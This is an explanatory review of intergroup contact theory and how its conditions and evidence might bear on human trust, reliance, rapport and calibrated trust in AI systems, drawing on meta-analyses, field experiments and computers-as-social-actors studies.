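# Intergroup contact research and human trust in AI systems

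## Contact theory, trust and calibration

Intergroup contact theory, a theory in social psychology, holds that contact between members of different social groups tends to reduce prejudice, a negative attitude towards people because of the group they belong to. It also holds that some circumstances make this more likely than others. The American psychologist Gordon Allport gave the theory its best-known form in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954). Later researchers applied it to more than race. The social psychologist Thomas Pettigrew's review *Intergroup Contact Theory* (1998) lists studies of attitudes towards old people, people with disabilities, people with AIDS and computer programmers.

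Some researchers now apply contact theory to chatbots and robots. If equal status and a shared task can bring two human groups closer, perhaps they also affect how people come to trust an artificial intelligence (AI) system or feel close to one. There is already a separate literature on trust in machines, much of it by engineers who study how people operate aircraft, ships and factories. These engineers have wanted people's trust to match what the machine can do, rather than wanting people to feel close to it.

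### Allport's conditions

Contact does not always reduce prejudice, and early field studies had mixed results. In the 1940s the sociologist Brophy interviewed white sailors in the US Merchant Marine, whose crews had recently become racially mixed. Sailors who had never served with a Black crewmate scored highest on Brophy's index of prejudice, and those who had done so on four or more voyages scored lowest. Birthplace and schooling made little difference. (Müller, Ninković and colleagues recount the study in an open textbook chapter, *Intergroup Contact Theory*.) By contrast, Pettigrew reports that white students from the North in an Alabama study became more prejudiced against Black people, on average, with each year they spent in the South.

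Allport argued that the effect of contact depends on its circumstances. In a passage reproduced on Tufts University's *Intergroup contact* page, he proposed that "equal status contact between majority and minority groups in the pursuit of common goals" may reduce prejudice. Support from law, custom or local atmosphere would greatly strengthen the effect, provided the contact also brought out the groups' common interests and common humanity. Later writers turned this passage into a list of four conditions.

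Equal status means that neither group outranks the other within the situation. Pettigrew concedes that equal status is hard to define. Some researchers look at the rank people bring with them, others at the rank they hold once they are together, and both groups have to perceive the equality. Common goals are aims that both groups actively work towards, such as a winning season for a racially mixed sports team. Cooperation means that the groups depend on each other to reach those aims and do not compete. Teammates who share a goal can still fail this condition if they are rivals for the same place in the side. Support from authorities covers laws, institutions and customs that approve of the contact. In mixed American housing projects of the 1950s, white tenants expected their neighbours to approve of friendliness towards Black residents, while those in segregated projects feared that other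 white people would shun them for it.

Pettigrew and the psychologist Linda Tropp pooled 515 studies in *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory* (2006) and concluded that Allport's four conditions help contact work but are not essential, and that they act together more than as four separate factors. This evidence favours Allport's own wording, which is looser than Pettigrew's reading that contact works only where all four conditions hold.

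By 1998 researchers had also proposed adding a common language, a prosperous economy and voluntary participation to Allport's four conditions, and Pettigrew complained of a "laundry list" that no result could refute. He still added one condition he considered essential, friendship potential, which is the degree to which a contact situation allows repeated, personal and reciprocal interaction. He drew on surveys of more than 3,800 people in France, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. Living in a mixed neighbourhood made people more likely to have a friend from another group, and their feelings towards minorities were directly related to having such a friend but not to living in the neighbourhood. Prejudiced people also avoided such friendships, which makes cause and effect harder to separate, but the estimated path from friendship to lower prejudice (−0.21) was stronger than the path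 from prejudice to fewer friendships (−0.14). Allport's four conditions may matter partly because they help friendships form.

### How contact might work

Allport specified when contact would reduce prejudice but not how. Researchers have since tested three mechanisms most often. Contact may increase people's knowledge of the outgroup, the group they do not see themselves as part of. It may reduce their anxiety about meeting its members. It may also increase empathy, so that they take its members' perspective and share their concerns.

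*How does intergroup contact reduce prejudice?* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2008) compares knowledge, anxiety and empathy as mechanisms. For each, it estimates the association between contact and the mechanism, and the association between the mechanism and prejudice with contact held constant. A mechanism needs both associations to account for any of the effect. The two figures were 0.22 and −0.08 for knowledge, −0.29 and 0.31 for anxiety, and 0.35 and −0.32 for empathy. Multiplying each pair and dividing by the overall association between contact and prejudice in the same samples gives the share of the effect that runs through each mechanism, which is about 6 per cent for knowledge and about 30 per cent each for anxiety and empathy.

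People who meet an outgroup learn about it, but this knowledge reduces their prejudice only a little. Feeling less anxious and more empathetic reduces it considerably more. Pettigrew and Tropp warn that these are associations and do not establish cause, and the three estimates come from partly different sets of studies (60 samples for anxiety, only 14 for empathy). The ranking still complicates applying the theory to AI, because a person taking advice from an AI most needs to know where it goes wrong, and knowledge is the weakest of the three routes by which contact between people seems to reduce prejudice.

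### Trust, reliance and rapport

Trust is a willingness to depend on another party when being let down would cause harm. Research on trust in machines usually starts from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by the engineers Lee and See. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when that person is uncertain and has something to lose. The agent can be a person or a machine. The review's evidence came from cockpits, control rooms and simulated factories, long before present chatbots, so its findings are out of date for AI. Its framework has lasted better, and a conference paper on AI agents, *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, still builds on it.

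Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, which is behaviour that follows a system's advice or output, whatever the person feels about the system. They argue that beliefs about a machine influence trust, trust influences the intention to use it, and that intention leads to reliance only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Another may doubt the controller but use it anyway, because people are also more likely to rely on a machine when they have little confidence in their own skill. A questionnaire and a log of accepted answers therefore measure different things, and researchers who collect only one cannot infer the other from it.

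Rapport is a feeling of closeness, ease and mutual understanding with a partner. People can feel it towards a chatbot whose tax advice they would never follow. They can also rely on a satnav without feeling any rapport with it. Rapport and reliance are still connected, however. Lee and See treat trust as ultimately an emotional response that analysis only partly informs, and they cite an experiment in which a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, although the photograph was no evidence that the article was right.

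Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable a system is, overall and from case to case. Overtrust is more trust than the system's reliability warrants, and undertrust is less. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits. *The More You Know* (Kraus and colleagues, 2019), a paper on automated driving, describes calibrated trust as a state with neither misuse nor disuse.

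The match between trust and capability matters as much from case to case as it does overall. Lee and See use "calibration" only for the overall match, and add two other qualities, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor if a system gets much better or much worse and the user's trust barely changes. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function of the system, or to a particular moment. A user whose trust is highly specific might trust a chatbot to tidy up a letter but doubt its legal citations, especially on obscure points.

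### One hundred choices

A small example shows how far a user's overall level of trust can diverge from their ability to tell good advice from bad. Suppose an AI advises on 100 choices with two options each and is right in 80 of them. A user who rejects its answer takes the other option, so the user earns a point by either following a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

| User | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Score |
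|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68 | 2 | 12 | 18 | 86 |
| B | 56 | 14 | 24 | 6 | 62 |
| C | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

Users A and B each follow the AI 70 times, so their reliance is equal by a simple count, but their scores differ by 24 points. User A follows 85 per cent of the right answers and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. User B follows 70 per cent of both, which is about what would be expected from choosing at random which answers to follow.

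User C also cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, or does not try, but scores well above B because the AI is usually right. For anyone who follows right and wrong answers at the same rate *p*, the expected score is 80*p* + 20(1 − *p*), or 20 + 60*p*, which is highest, at 80, when *p* = 1. Someone who followed 80 per cent of the answers, to match the AI's record, would score only 68 on average. C may think the AI is infallible, which is overtrust, or may know that it errs one time in five and judge that following it is still the best option. Only a separate measure of trust, not C's behaviour, could show which C believes.

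Suppose a friendlier version of the system raises B's trust until B behaves like C. The score rises by 18 points, but accepted errors also rise, from 14 to 20. B now accepts six more wrong answers and 24 more right ones, so the change leaves B worse off if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The effect also depends on the AI's accuracy. If the AI had been right in only 40 cases out of 100, the same rise in reliance would have cut the score from 46 to 40.

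### Where the two aims differ

Contact researchers would count the change from B to C as a success if the attitude behind it had become warmer. That makes sense for prejudice, where less is better. But calibration can fail in either direction, so the same rise in trust may correct undertrust in one user and produce overtrust in another. Lee and See advised designers, "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

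Researchers have found that friendly contact between groups can lead to something like overtrust. In *The Irony of Harmony* (2009), Tamar Saguy and colleagues put participants into groups with high or low power and had them discuss either what the groups had in common or how they differed. Discussing what they had in common led members of the low-power groups to expect fairer treatment from the high-power groups, an expectation that Saguy and colleagues called false in their subtitle.

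The aims also differ on generalisation, the spread of an attitude from the individual met to that individual's whole group. Contact theorists hope for it, since a change limited to one neighbour does little for the rest of the neighbour's group. For a user of AI, it can be a mistake, because good experience with one system is weak evidence about another with different training. Even within one system, competence at one task may be little guide to competence at the next. In the plant simulations that Lee and See reviewed, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. That is a failure to generalise by the standards of contact theory, but the operators' trust was well calibrated.

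More exposure can help reduce both prejudice and distrust of machines, at first. Prejudiced people avoid the outgroup and so miss experiences that might change their minds. Similarly, operators who distrust a machine leave it switched off and see little of what it can do. But Lee and See describe another feedback loop that has no obvious counterpart in prejudice research. People monitor a highly trusted machine less often, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults.

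To be useful for AI, the contact conditions would have to move people from B towards A, which is a more exact outcome than warmth. Where people undertrust a reliable system, moving them towards C may also be an improvement, but a condition that only ever pushes people towards C will do harm when the system is unreliable.

If equal status improves calibration, people who regard an AI as a peer should reject more of its wrong answers than people who defer to it, and accept more of its right answers than people who look down on it. For common goals to improve calibration, sharing a goal with the system would have to make users better at judging whether the system is achieving it. This is a demanding condition, because a shared goal bears mainly on a machine's purpose, which Lee and See distinguish from its performance. An AI built to serve exactly what its user wants can still be wrong 20 times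 in 100.

Users may also fail to perceive a condition that the designer has built in. *From Interaction to Attitude* (2025) reports on a study of mental illness stigma in which people talked with a chatbot named Holly. In one group that did a cooperative task with Holly, most interviewees felt that they and Holly had equal status and shared goals. In another group that did the same task, only a few felt that they shared a goal with Holly. The study measured stigma, so it applies contact theory's conditions to a chatbot but keeps the theory's usual measure of success. That measure does not show whether people could tell when to believe Holly.

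For cooperation to improve calibration, working alongside a system would have to show people where it fails. It might equally teach them to stop looking. In the older automation studies, operators handling several tasks missed failures that people with nothing else to do nearly always caught. For support from authorities to improve calibration, it would have to follow the test results, so that trust rises when an employer or regulator endorses a reliable system and falls when the endorsement is withdrawn. Social backing can influence people even when it is inaccurate. False alarms normally make operators slower to respond to warnings, but in one experiment that Lee and See cite, gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the effect.

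If friendship potential improved calibration, users would be better at spotting errors in their fortieth conversation than in their fourth. Repeated use does give them more errors to learn from, if they find out which answers were wrong. But the friendships Pettigrew described grow through self-disclosure and affection, which can deepen for months without the user discovering a wrong answer.

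## What experiments with human groups show about the contact conditions

If Allport's conditions predict little about contact between human groups, we have little reason to expect them to predict how people come to trust an AI. Four large reviews since 2006 have each found that contact reduces prejudice on average. But the estimates have mostly shrunk as methods have improved, and comparisons between studies no longer show that contact works better when it meets all the conditions. A few experiments that varied one condition offer more support.

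Most of the results below are in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual scores spread. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 54th percentile, and an effect of 0.4 would move them to about the 66th.

### From 515 studies to 27

*A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory* combined 515 studies covering about 250,000 people in 38 countries. Pettigrew and Tropp expressed each result as a correlation between contact and prejudice, where 0 means no link and −1 means a perfect inverse relationship. The average was about −0.21, equivalent to a difference in prejudice of about 0.43 standard deviations between people with and without contact. In 94 per cent of the samples, more contact went with less prejudice.

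Most of these studies could not show that contact reduced prejudice. Only 5 per cent were true experiments, which randomly assign people to have contact, and 71 per cent were surveys or field studies, where the same correlation would appear if tolerant people sought out other groups. Pettigrew and Tropp replied that the correlation was stronger in samples where people had no choice about the contact (−0.28) than where they had full choice (−0.22), and stronger in true experiments (−0.34) than in surveys and field studies (−0.20).

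Pettigrew and Tropp could not rate each of Allport's conditions in most studies, because the original reports described the contact in too little detail. Instead, they compared programmes designed around the conditions with all other contact. The 134 samples from such programmes averaged −0.29 and the rest averaged −0.20, or roughly 0.6 and 0.4 standard deviations. Studies of these programmes also tended to use better research methods, but the programmes kept a smaller advantage after adjustment for this.

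Within the 134 samples, however, none of common goals, cooperation or equal status predicted the size of the effect. The effect was about the same in the 31 samples with only the support of authorities (−0.286) as in the 103 with two or more conditions (−0.290). Organised programmes had larger effects, but the number of conditions they met made no visible difference. Some other feature of these programmes, such as their content or staff, might explain the larger effects.

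*The contact hypothesis re-evaluated* (Paluck, Green and Green, 2019) found only 27 studies that assigned contact at random and measured prejudice at least a day after the contact began. On average, contact reduced prejudice by 0.39 standard deviations, close to the earlier figure, and prejudice was lower with contact in 24 of the 27 comparisons. But the effects tended to be smaller in larger studies. The average effect was also only 0.016 in the three studies with pre-analysis plans, in which researchers set out in advance how they will analyse their data, compared with 0.451 in the others.

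Pettigrew and Tropp had argued that more rigorous studies find larger effects, and Paluck and colleagues found the reverse, but the two teams meant different things by rigour. Pettigrew and Tropp looked for reliable questionnaires, good control groups and experimental designs, while Paluck and colleagues looked at whether researchers had committed to an analysis before seeing the data. Three such studies are too few to settle the matter, but they gave later reviewers a reason to look at registered experiments separately.

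Paluck and colleagues concluded that the evidence on contact was still inconclusive, and they had almost no evidence on Allport's conditions. No study in their set had varied any of these conditions experimentally, and no study of racial or ethnic contact had included people over 25.

### How publication bias inflates an effect

Publication bias arises when studies with statistically significant results are more likely to be published than studies without them. Researchers may not submit a null result, or a journal may reject it. Like publication bias, the related problem of p-hacking can occur without anyone acting dishonestly. It happens when researchers try several outcomes or sets of control variables and report whichever gives a significant result.

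Selective publication inflates the results of small studies most. Suppose contact reduces prejudice by 0.1 standard deviations. In an experiment with 50 people in each group, an estimate has to exceed about 0.4 to count as significant by the usual standard. If journals print only significant results in the expected direction, every printed study of this size will report an effect about four or more times the true one. With 1,250 people in each group, the threshold falls to about 0.08, so an accurate estimate can be published. This would produce the pattern that Paluck and colleagues found, with larger studies reporting smaller effects.

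Pettigrew and Tropp had checked for publication bias in several ways, and most checks were reassuring. Unpublished studies, for example, showed a slightly stronger link than published ones. But one method suggested that many small studies with weak results were missing, and the overall link between contact and prejudice was no longer significant after correcting for them.

Preregistration offers a more direct check. Researchers publicly post an experiment's basic details, including its main outcomes, before they run it. They can still abandon the study if the results disappoint them, but reviewers can follow up on the posted record. Readers can also compare the promised outcomes with the reported ones.

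### Two recent estimates

*Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) drew its experiments from public registries instead of journals. Lowe found 53 eligible contact experiments among 2,483 registrations that matched the search terms, and obtained results for 41 of the experiments, which had 39,623 participants in 23 countries. Lowe counted only effects on outcomes that the researchers had registered in advance as primary. The researchers had reported an average of 92 per cent of these outcomes, which limited the scope for selective reporting, and smaller studies no longer showed larger effects.

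The average effect across 25 experiments was 0.08 standard deviations, enough to raise the share of people giving a tolerant answer from 50 to 54 per cent. All 25 used what Lowe calls clean comparisons, in which the amount of contact with the other group varies but the activity does not. Some compared mixed sports teams with single-group teams. Lowe estimates that about a quarter of future contact programmes would have negative effects.

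Even a clean comparison between two groups can mislead without a third group that received no intervention. Scacco and Warren placed Christian and Muslim men in Nigeria in mixed or single-religion computer classes for 16 weeks. Men from the mixed classes later discriminated less than men from the single-religion classes. But Paluck and colleagues recount that this difference arose because men from the single-religion classes discriminated more than men who had taken no class, not because the mixed classes had reduced prejudice.

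Lowe's August 2024 draft of the review gave a lower figure, about 0.05 standard deviations, from 34 experiments. The 2025 version added a third registry and included seven experiments with online contact, up from three. The additional online experiments may explain part of the increase in the figure, since online contact had effects about 0.25 standard deviations larger than in-person contact.

Six of the seven online experiments used only text messages, and six brought together political opponents, typically a Democrat and a Republican in the United States. Lowe suggests that the extra effect online may arise because people are less anxious there, because online experiments hold their attention better, or because participants are more inclined to give the answers they think the researchers want. If lower anxiety is the reason, the extra effect might carry over to chatbots, which people also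 use largely through text. If participants were trying to please the researchers, there may be no extra effect to carry over.

*Reducing Prejudice* (Clochard, 2026) included both registered and unregistered experiments, provided that they assigned contact at random and the groups met in person. The average effect across the 61 papers was 0.29 standard deviations. It was 0.15 in the 24 registered papers and 0.38 in the 37 unregistered ones. Correcting for publication bias reduced the overall average to 0.24, and a separate correction for p-hacking reduced it to 0.17. Only 8 of the 209 measured effects were significantly negative.

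| Review | Evidence | Average effect (standard deviations) | Registered studies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515 studies, mostly surveys and field studies | 0.43 | not reported |
| Paluck and colleagues | 27 randomised studies | 0.39 | 0.02 (3 studies) |
| Lowe | 41 registered experiments | not applicable | 0.08 (clean comparisons) |
| Clochard | 61 papers with randomised contact in person | 0.29 | 0.15 (24 papers) |

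Much of the gap between the last two reviews comes from what they count. Clochard includes comparisons between people in a contact programme and people in no programme, which also capture the effects of anything else the programme offered, such as job training. Lowe's average for such comparisons was 0.13, close to Clochard's 0.15. The choice of outcomes also matters. When Lowe applied the stricter rules to 13 studies that also appeared in an earlier version of Clochard's review, their average fell from 0.12 to 0.04. These results suggest that contact usually helps a little, by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

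### Comparing studies that meet the conditions with studies that do not

Lowe's review includes 14 in-person experiments with clean comparisons that met all four of Allport's conditions. Their average effect was slightly smaller than that of the full set. Some of these experiments were about as favourable to contact as real life allows. Finseraas and Kotsadam studied Norwegian recruits who shared randomly assigned rooms during eight weeks of boot camp. The recruits had equal rank, shared their unit's goals, needed each other to complete their tasks and lived under an authority that enforced the arrangement. Contact with ethnic minorities improved their opinion of immigrants' work ethic, but did not make them more likely to think that immigrants made Norway a better place to live. In Hungary, Elwert and colleagues randomised school seating plans, creating several hundred hours of contact between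 pupils of different ethnicities. Even with more than 2,000 pupils, they detected no effect on discrimination or friendships.

Most contact experiments meet most of the conditions, so Lowe had few studies that clearly failed to meet a condition to compare with those that met it. It is also hard to tell whether a given study meets a condition. Clochard found that 53 of the 61 papers claimed to meet at least one, usually with little discussion. Clochard tried to replace these claims with outside ratings.

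Online participants read extracts describing how people had met in each experiment. They scored each encounter from 0 to 100 for common goals (which Clochard merges with cooperation), equal status, support from authorities, friendship potential and how positive it was. A second group guessed the first group's average scores, with a chance of a bonus for accuracy. Clochard used these guesses as the ratings. Clochard and ChatGPT also rated every study. No study scored above 90 on any condition.

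For each condition, the table shows the change in a study's effect, in standard deviations, associated with a ten-point higher rating, holding the other four ratings constant. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Condition | Rated by online participants | Rated by Clochard | Rated by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common goals | −0.10* | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Equal status | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
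| Positive encounter | +0.15* | +0.09 | +0.03 |
| Support from authorities | +0.04 | +0.11* | +0.01 |
| Friendship potential | −0.01 | −0.07 | +0.06 |

In the online participants' ratings only, positive encounters are linked to larger effects and common goals to smaller ones. Clochard's introduction also lists support from authorities among the conditions linked to larger effects, but that link appears only in Clochard's own ratings. Clochard had brought in other raters because someone who already knows a study's results may rate it differently. Equal status and friendship potential have no significant link to effect size in any of the ratings.

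Clochard warns against concluding from the negative figure for common goals that giving two groups a shared aim makes contact less effective. The conditions tend to occur together, so the effect of any one is hard to isolate. The studies also differ in many other ways. Experiments based on discussions had an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 for those with classmates and 0.16 for those in armies. If raters see more common goals in a barracks or a classroom than in a single conversation, some other feature of those settings could produce the negative figure.

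Clochard considers two further explanations. One is that researchers whose experiments lacked common goals may have written them up only when the results were strong. But adjusting for the precision of each study, one way to allow for publication bias, did not remove the link. The other is that scores for common goals ran only from 43 to 86, so the studies provide little evidence about contact with no common goals, or between people whose goals conflict. With so many characteristics tested on 209 effects, some links will also look significant by chance.

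### Teammates and opponents

An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by varying a condition at random within one study. Lowe did this in *Types of contact* (2021), a field experiment with cricket teams in India that Lowe's later review summarises. Lowe randomly assigned men from different castes to single-caste or mixed teams, and also chose each team's opponents at random. Chance therefore decided how many men from other castes a player had as teammates, who shared the goal of winning, and how many he met as opponents, who wanted him to lose.

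Having teammates from other castes strongly improved how players behaved towards other castes. When players later chose a team for a future match, those whose teammates had all come from other castes picked roughly 50 per cent more other-caste players. They also traded more and made more friends with other-caste men who had not been on their team, though these effects were weaker. Playing against men from other castes seemed to have the opposite effect. Lowe calls those estimates imprecise, but Clochard counts the effect on one of the measures among the eight significantly negative effects in the 61 papers.

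Lowe also varied the players' pay. Some teams earned money based on each man's own performance, which made teammates compete with one another, and others based on the team's performance, which rewarded cooperation. Having teammates from other castes helped about equally under both schemes. Some rivalry within the team did not undo the benefit once the men shared the goal of winning, so common goals and cooperation may not matter equally.

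This is the best evidence that common goals make contact work better, but the experiment changed more than the players' goals. As Clochard points out, opponents also have less pleasant encounters and less chance of becoming friends. The experiment also compared shared goals with opposed ones. People seldom use an AI as an opponent, so comparing a shared goal with none would be more useful for AI.

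The cricket study also measured trust with a game in which one player decides how much money to send to a partner, who may return some or keep it all. Men from single-caste teams sent more than men in the control group, whatever the partner's caste. Men whose teams included existing friends also sent more. Spending time with familiar people seems to have made them more trusting in general. But the amount sent measures only how much the men trusted their partners and doesn't measure how well that trust matched the partners' trustworthiness.

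In a 2023 experiment in a West Bengal factory, which Lowe also recounts, Ghosh randomly assigned Hindu workers to all-Hindu teams or to teams that included Muslims. Some teams did assembly-line work that required constant coordination, while others did tasks that people could do largely on their own. Mixed teams were less productive at the closely coordinated work, but mixing tended to improve Hindus' attitudes only in that work. Cooperation with an AI may therefore not bring both a warmer relationship and better results.

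### Equal status between political opponents

Greene and colleagues tested equal status in Mexico by pairing supporters of opposing political parties online for a ten-minute task (*Interacting as equals reduces partisan polarization in Mexico*, 2025, as described by Lowe). The pairs answered trivia questions and discussed whether people value friendship or professional success more. Some participants, chosen at random, were told that both partners' answers would count equally towards the pair's reward, while others were told that only one partner's answers would count. A control group did not do the task.

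Both versions immediately made participants more tolerant in their behavior towards supporters of the other party, but the effect lasted only among those who had worked as equals. Lowe suggests that the contact conditions may matter more for how long an effect lasts than for its initial size. If so, a study that measures attitudes only at the end of a session could miss the benefit of equal status. This is a problem for AI research that relies on single sessions.

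Every participant who did the task had a partner from the other party, so the experiment cannot show how much of the initial effect came from meeting an opponent and how much from doing a pleasant task with any partner. The comparison between equal and unequal pairs avoids this problem. But the unequal pairs differed only in whose answers earned the reward, which is a much milder inequality than a difference in rank or expertise. The result is weak evidence about what happens when one partner knows far more than the other, as an AI adviser often does.

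The content of a conversation may matter more than who takes part in it. In Florida, Broockman and Kalla sent canvassers to people's doors and randomised both whether the canvasser was transgender and whether the conversation was about transgender people or recycling. In the conversations about transgender people, canvassers asked residents to consider another person's perspective. These conversations raised tolerance by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. In Lowe's reanalysis, meeting a transgender canvasser raised tolerance by about 0.1 standard deviations at the first follow-up and had no clear effect after that. Three later experiments replicated the benefit of the conversation, but it was about half as large.

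### From the people met to the whole group

Pettigrew and Tropp found that the benefits of contact usually generalised from the people met to their whole group. The correlation between contact and prejudice was −0.23 for the people met and −0.21 for the outgroup as a whole, and the difference was not significant. Contact was even correlated with less prejudice toward other groups that had taken no part in it (−0.19).

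Lowe reached a less hopeful conclusion. Within the same experiments, contact had a smaller effect on attitudes and behaviour towards the whole outgroup than on outcomes that could include the people participants had met, such as their number of outgroup friends. The difference was 0.14 to 0.2 standard deviations. In one of these experiments, Mousa randomly assigned Iraqi Christians to all-Christian football teams or to teams that included Muslims. Six months after the programme ended, Christians from the mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims, but no more likely to visit a restaurant in Mosul, attend a mixed social event or donate to a mixed charity.

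In a direct test, Clochard found no significant difference between the average effect on attitudes towards the whole outgroup (0.30 standard deviations) and towards the people met (0.23). The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because only 11 of Clochard's papers measured attitudes towards the people met, which makes the estimate of the difference very imprecise. Its margin of error runs from an effect on the whole group about 0.29 smaller than the effect on the people met to one about 0.25 larger, which easily includes the gap that Lowe reports.

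Lowe's method suits the question better because it compares two outcomes of the same contact, while Clochard mostly compares different studies with different participants and programmes. But few experiments measured both outcomes (six with clean comparisons and six with broader ones), and Lowe calls the evidence suggestive. The safest conclusion is that contact changes relationships with the people met more reliably than it changes opinions of their group.

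People may have good reason not to generalise from one person, who is weak evidence about thousands of others. They may also protect an existing stereotype by treating the person they like as an exception. To test whether the number of people met matters, Chakraborty and colleagues randomly assigned Hindus to work either with the same Muslim for six days or with a different Muslim each day. Working with one person produced more social and economic ties, which fits Pettigrew's emphasis on friendship. But only those who met a different person each day changed their beliefs about Muslims in general, and neither arrangement changed how participants behaved towards Muslims as a group.

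## Whether people treat an AI as a member of another group

The studies of cricket teams, barracks and factory lines all involved contact between people. To apply their results to AI, we have to assume that people respond to a machine much as they respond to a person, and that they see it as a member of another group. But someone could be courteous to a chatbot without thinking of it as part of any group, or dislike AI in general without responding socially to a particular system.

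### Politeness to a computer's face

In *The Media Equation* (1996), Reeves and Nass argued that people's dealings with computers, television and new media are "fundamentally social and natural". The claim about computers is known as "computers are social actors", after a 1994 paper by Nass and colleagues. Reeves and Nass's explanation is that for nearly all of human history anything that acted socially was a person, so the brain evolved no separate way of responding to a machine that does the same. They reported this response in every group they had tested, including technology experts, and said that people could override it only with effort.

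Reeves and Nass argued that people respond socially to computers even when they know it makes no sense, and that they don't notice themselves doing it. Asking people whether they treat a computer like a person is therefore a poor test of whether they do. Reeves and Nass distinguished this behavior from anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities such as feelings or intentions to something that is not human, which they considered rare.

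Nass and colleagues' best-known experiment tested whether people are polite to computers. If a teacher asks how the lesson went, most people answer more kindly than they would if someone else asked. The experiment put Stanford undergraduates in this situation with a computer as the teacher. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the procedure in detail. The computer displayed 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and then a 12-question test. Every student then saw a score of eight correct answers, whatever they had put, along with praise for the computer's teaching. The students then rated the session on a list of adjectives such as "friendly" and "competent". Those who did so on the same computer gave an average score of 5.6, while those who used an identical computer in another room gave 4.5.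 The students gave kinder ratings on the computer that had taught them even though its text never used the word "I" or mentioned emotions.

Each group had only ten students, however, so the gap of roughly 1.5 standard deviations may be inflated, as significant results from small samples tend to be. The study also compared one computer with another, with no human teacher, so it could show that people apply a rule of manners to a machine but not that they apply it as strongly as they would to a person. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) compared responses to human and computer interviewers. Participants tried harder to defer to, engage or appease an interviewer they took to be human, and Aharoni and Fridlund concluded that the computer "did not merit equivalent social status".

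### Later replications

Heyselaar repeated the 1994 experiment with 132 people at a Dutch university, following the original scripts. The average score was 5.7 on both the same computer and the other one. This result rules out anything close to the original effect, although a sample of this size could miss an effect of 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations.

Heyselaar's explanation is that people respond socially to technology only while it is new. In the early 1990s, even daily computer users mostly wrote documents and emails, so a computer that taught and gave feedback was new to them. Heyselaar finds the same pattern in other studies, where people responded socially to a talking navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or robots in 2021. But it is hard to see why a chatbot was old technology in 2003 if a robot was still new in 2016. The original study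 had only ten students per group, so it may have overestimated the effect. Heyselaar also suggests that people may now assume computers share data, in which case participants may have been polite in both rooms.

Other results are mixed. In *Media Equation Revisited*, 63 people talked for ten minutes with Max, an animated character, and rated Max more favourably when Max asked for the ratings. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* is a near-replication of a 2019 study on chatbots with a conversational, human-like style. It reproduced only some of the original results, and the effects were generally smaller. *One size fits all?* reports that people did not act as considerately towards robots as they do towards humans.

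Researchers have not abandoned the claim. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) calls the claim's core assumption valid, with possible limits for desktop computers. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* accepts Heyselaar's result but predicts that chatbots will be different, because they are still new and give richer social cues. If novelty is the reason, the effect should fade as chatbots become ordinary.

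People don't seem especially polite to AI in everyday use. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified the user's tone in 250,000 conversations with AI. Users wrote blunt commands with no softening language in 81.5 per cent of the conversations and were polite in only 5.6 per cent. Without data on how the same people write to colleagues, these figures can't show that they treat AI differently. People who type curt requests may also still flatter a chatbot that asks for feedback. If they do, trust scores will be inflated when a chatbot administers the questionnaire about itself.

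People do not necessarily treat an AI as a member of an outgroup. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites an early finding that people favoured a computer that belonged to their own team. Assigning the computer to their team was evidently enough for people to treat it as part of their group, even though it was a machine. But the framework also notes that these experiments typically involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules, whereas current chatbots can remember and adapt to a user.

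### The same words with a different label

If people do see AI as an outgroup, they may think less of a message because an AI wrote it. Researchers can test this by keeping the words the same and changing only what readers believe about the author. Rubin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, which reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional situation and received a reply written by a language model. Those who believed the reply came from another person rated it as more empathic and supportive, and felt more positive emotions afterward, than those who believed it came from an AI. Participants who thought a person had replied but suspected that the person had used AI for help also gave lower ratings.

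In Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025), perceived empathy was 0.34 standard deviations lower when replies were labelled as AI. Zhao repeated the study with a newer model and 272 participants, and *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* reports a gap of 0.47. Zhao also measured a sense of mutual warmth, energy, trust and respect, which was 0.37 standard deviations lower under the AI label. This measure is closer to rapport than to trust, because participants did not have to depend on the reply.

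*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) reports much weaker effects. Participants rated advice to a friend facing a possible breakup, half of it written by people and half by GPT-4. In the first experiment, with 641 people, labelling the advice as human or AI made no significant difference to any rating. But the researchers had already excluded 288 people who couldn't recall their instructions, which suggests that the label was easy to overlook. In the second experiment, with 500 people, the researchers repeated the label on every page beside a picture of a person or a robot. The AI label then lowered ratings of overall quality by 0.26 standard deviations and of emotional empathy by 0.21. Under either label, participants rated GPT-4's advice higher in quality than the advice written by people.

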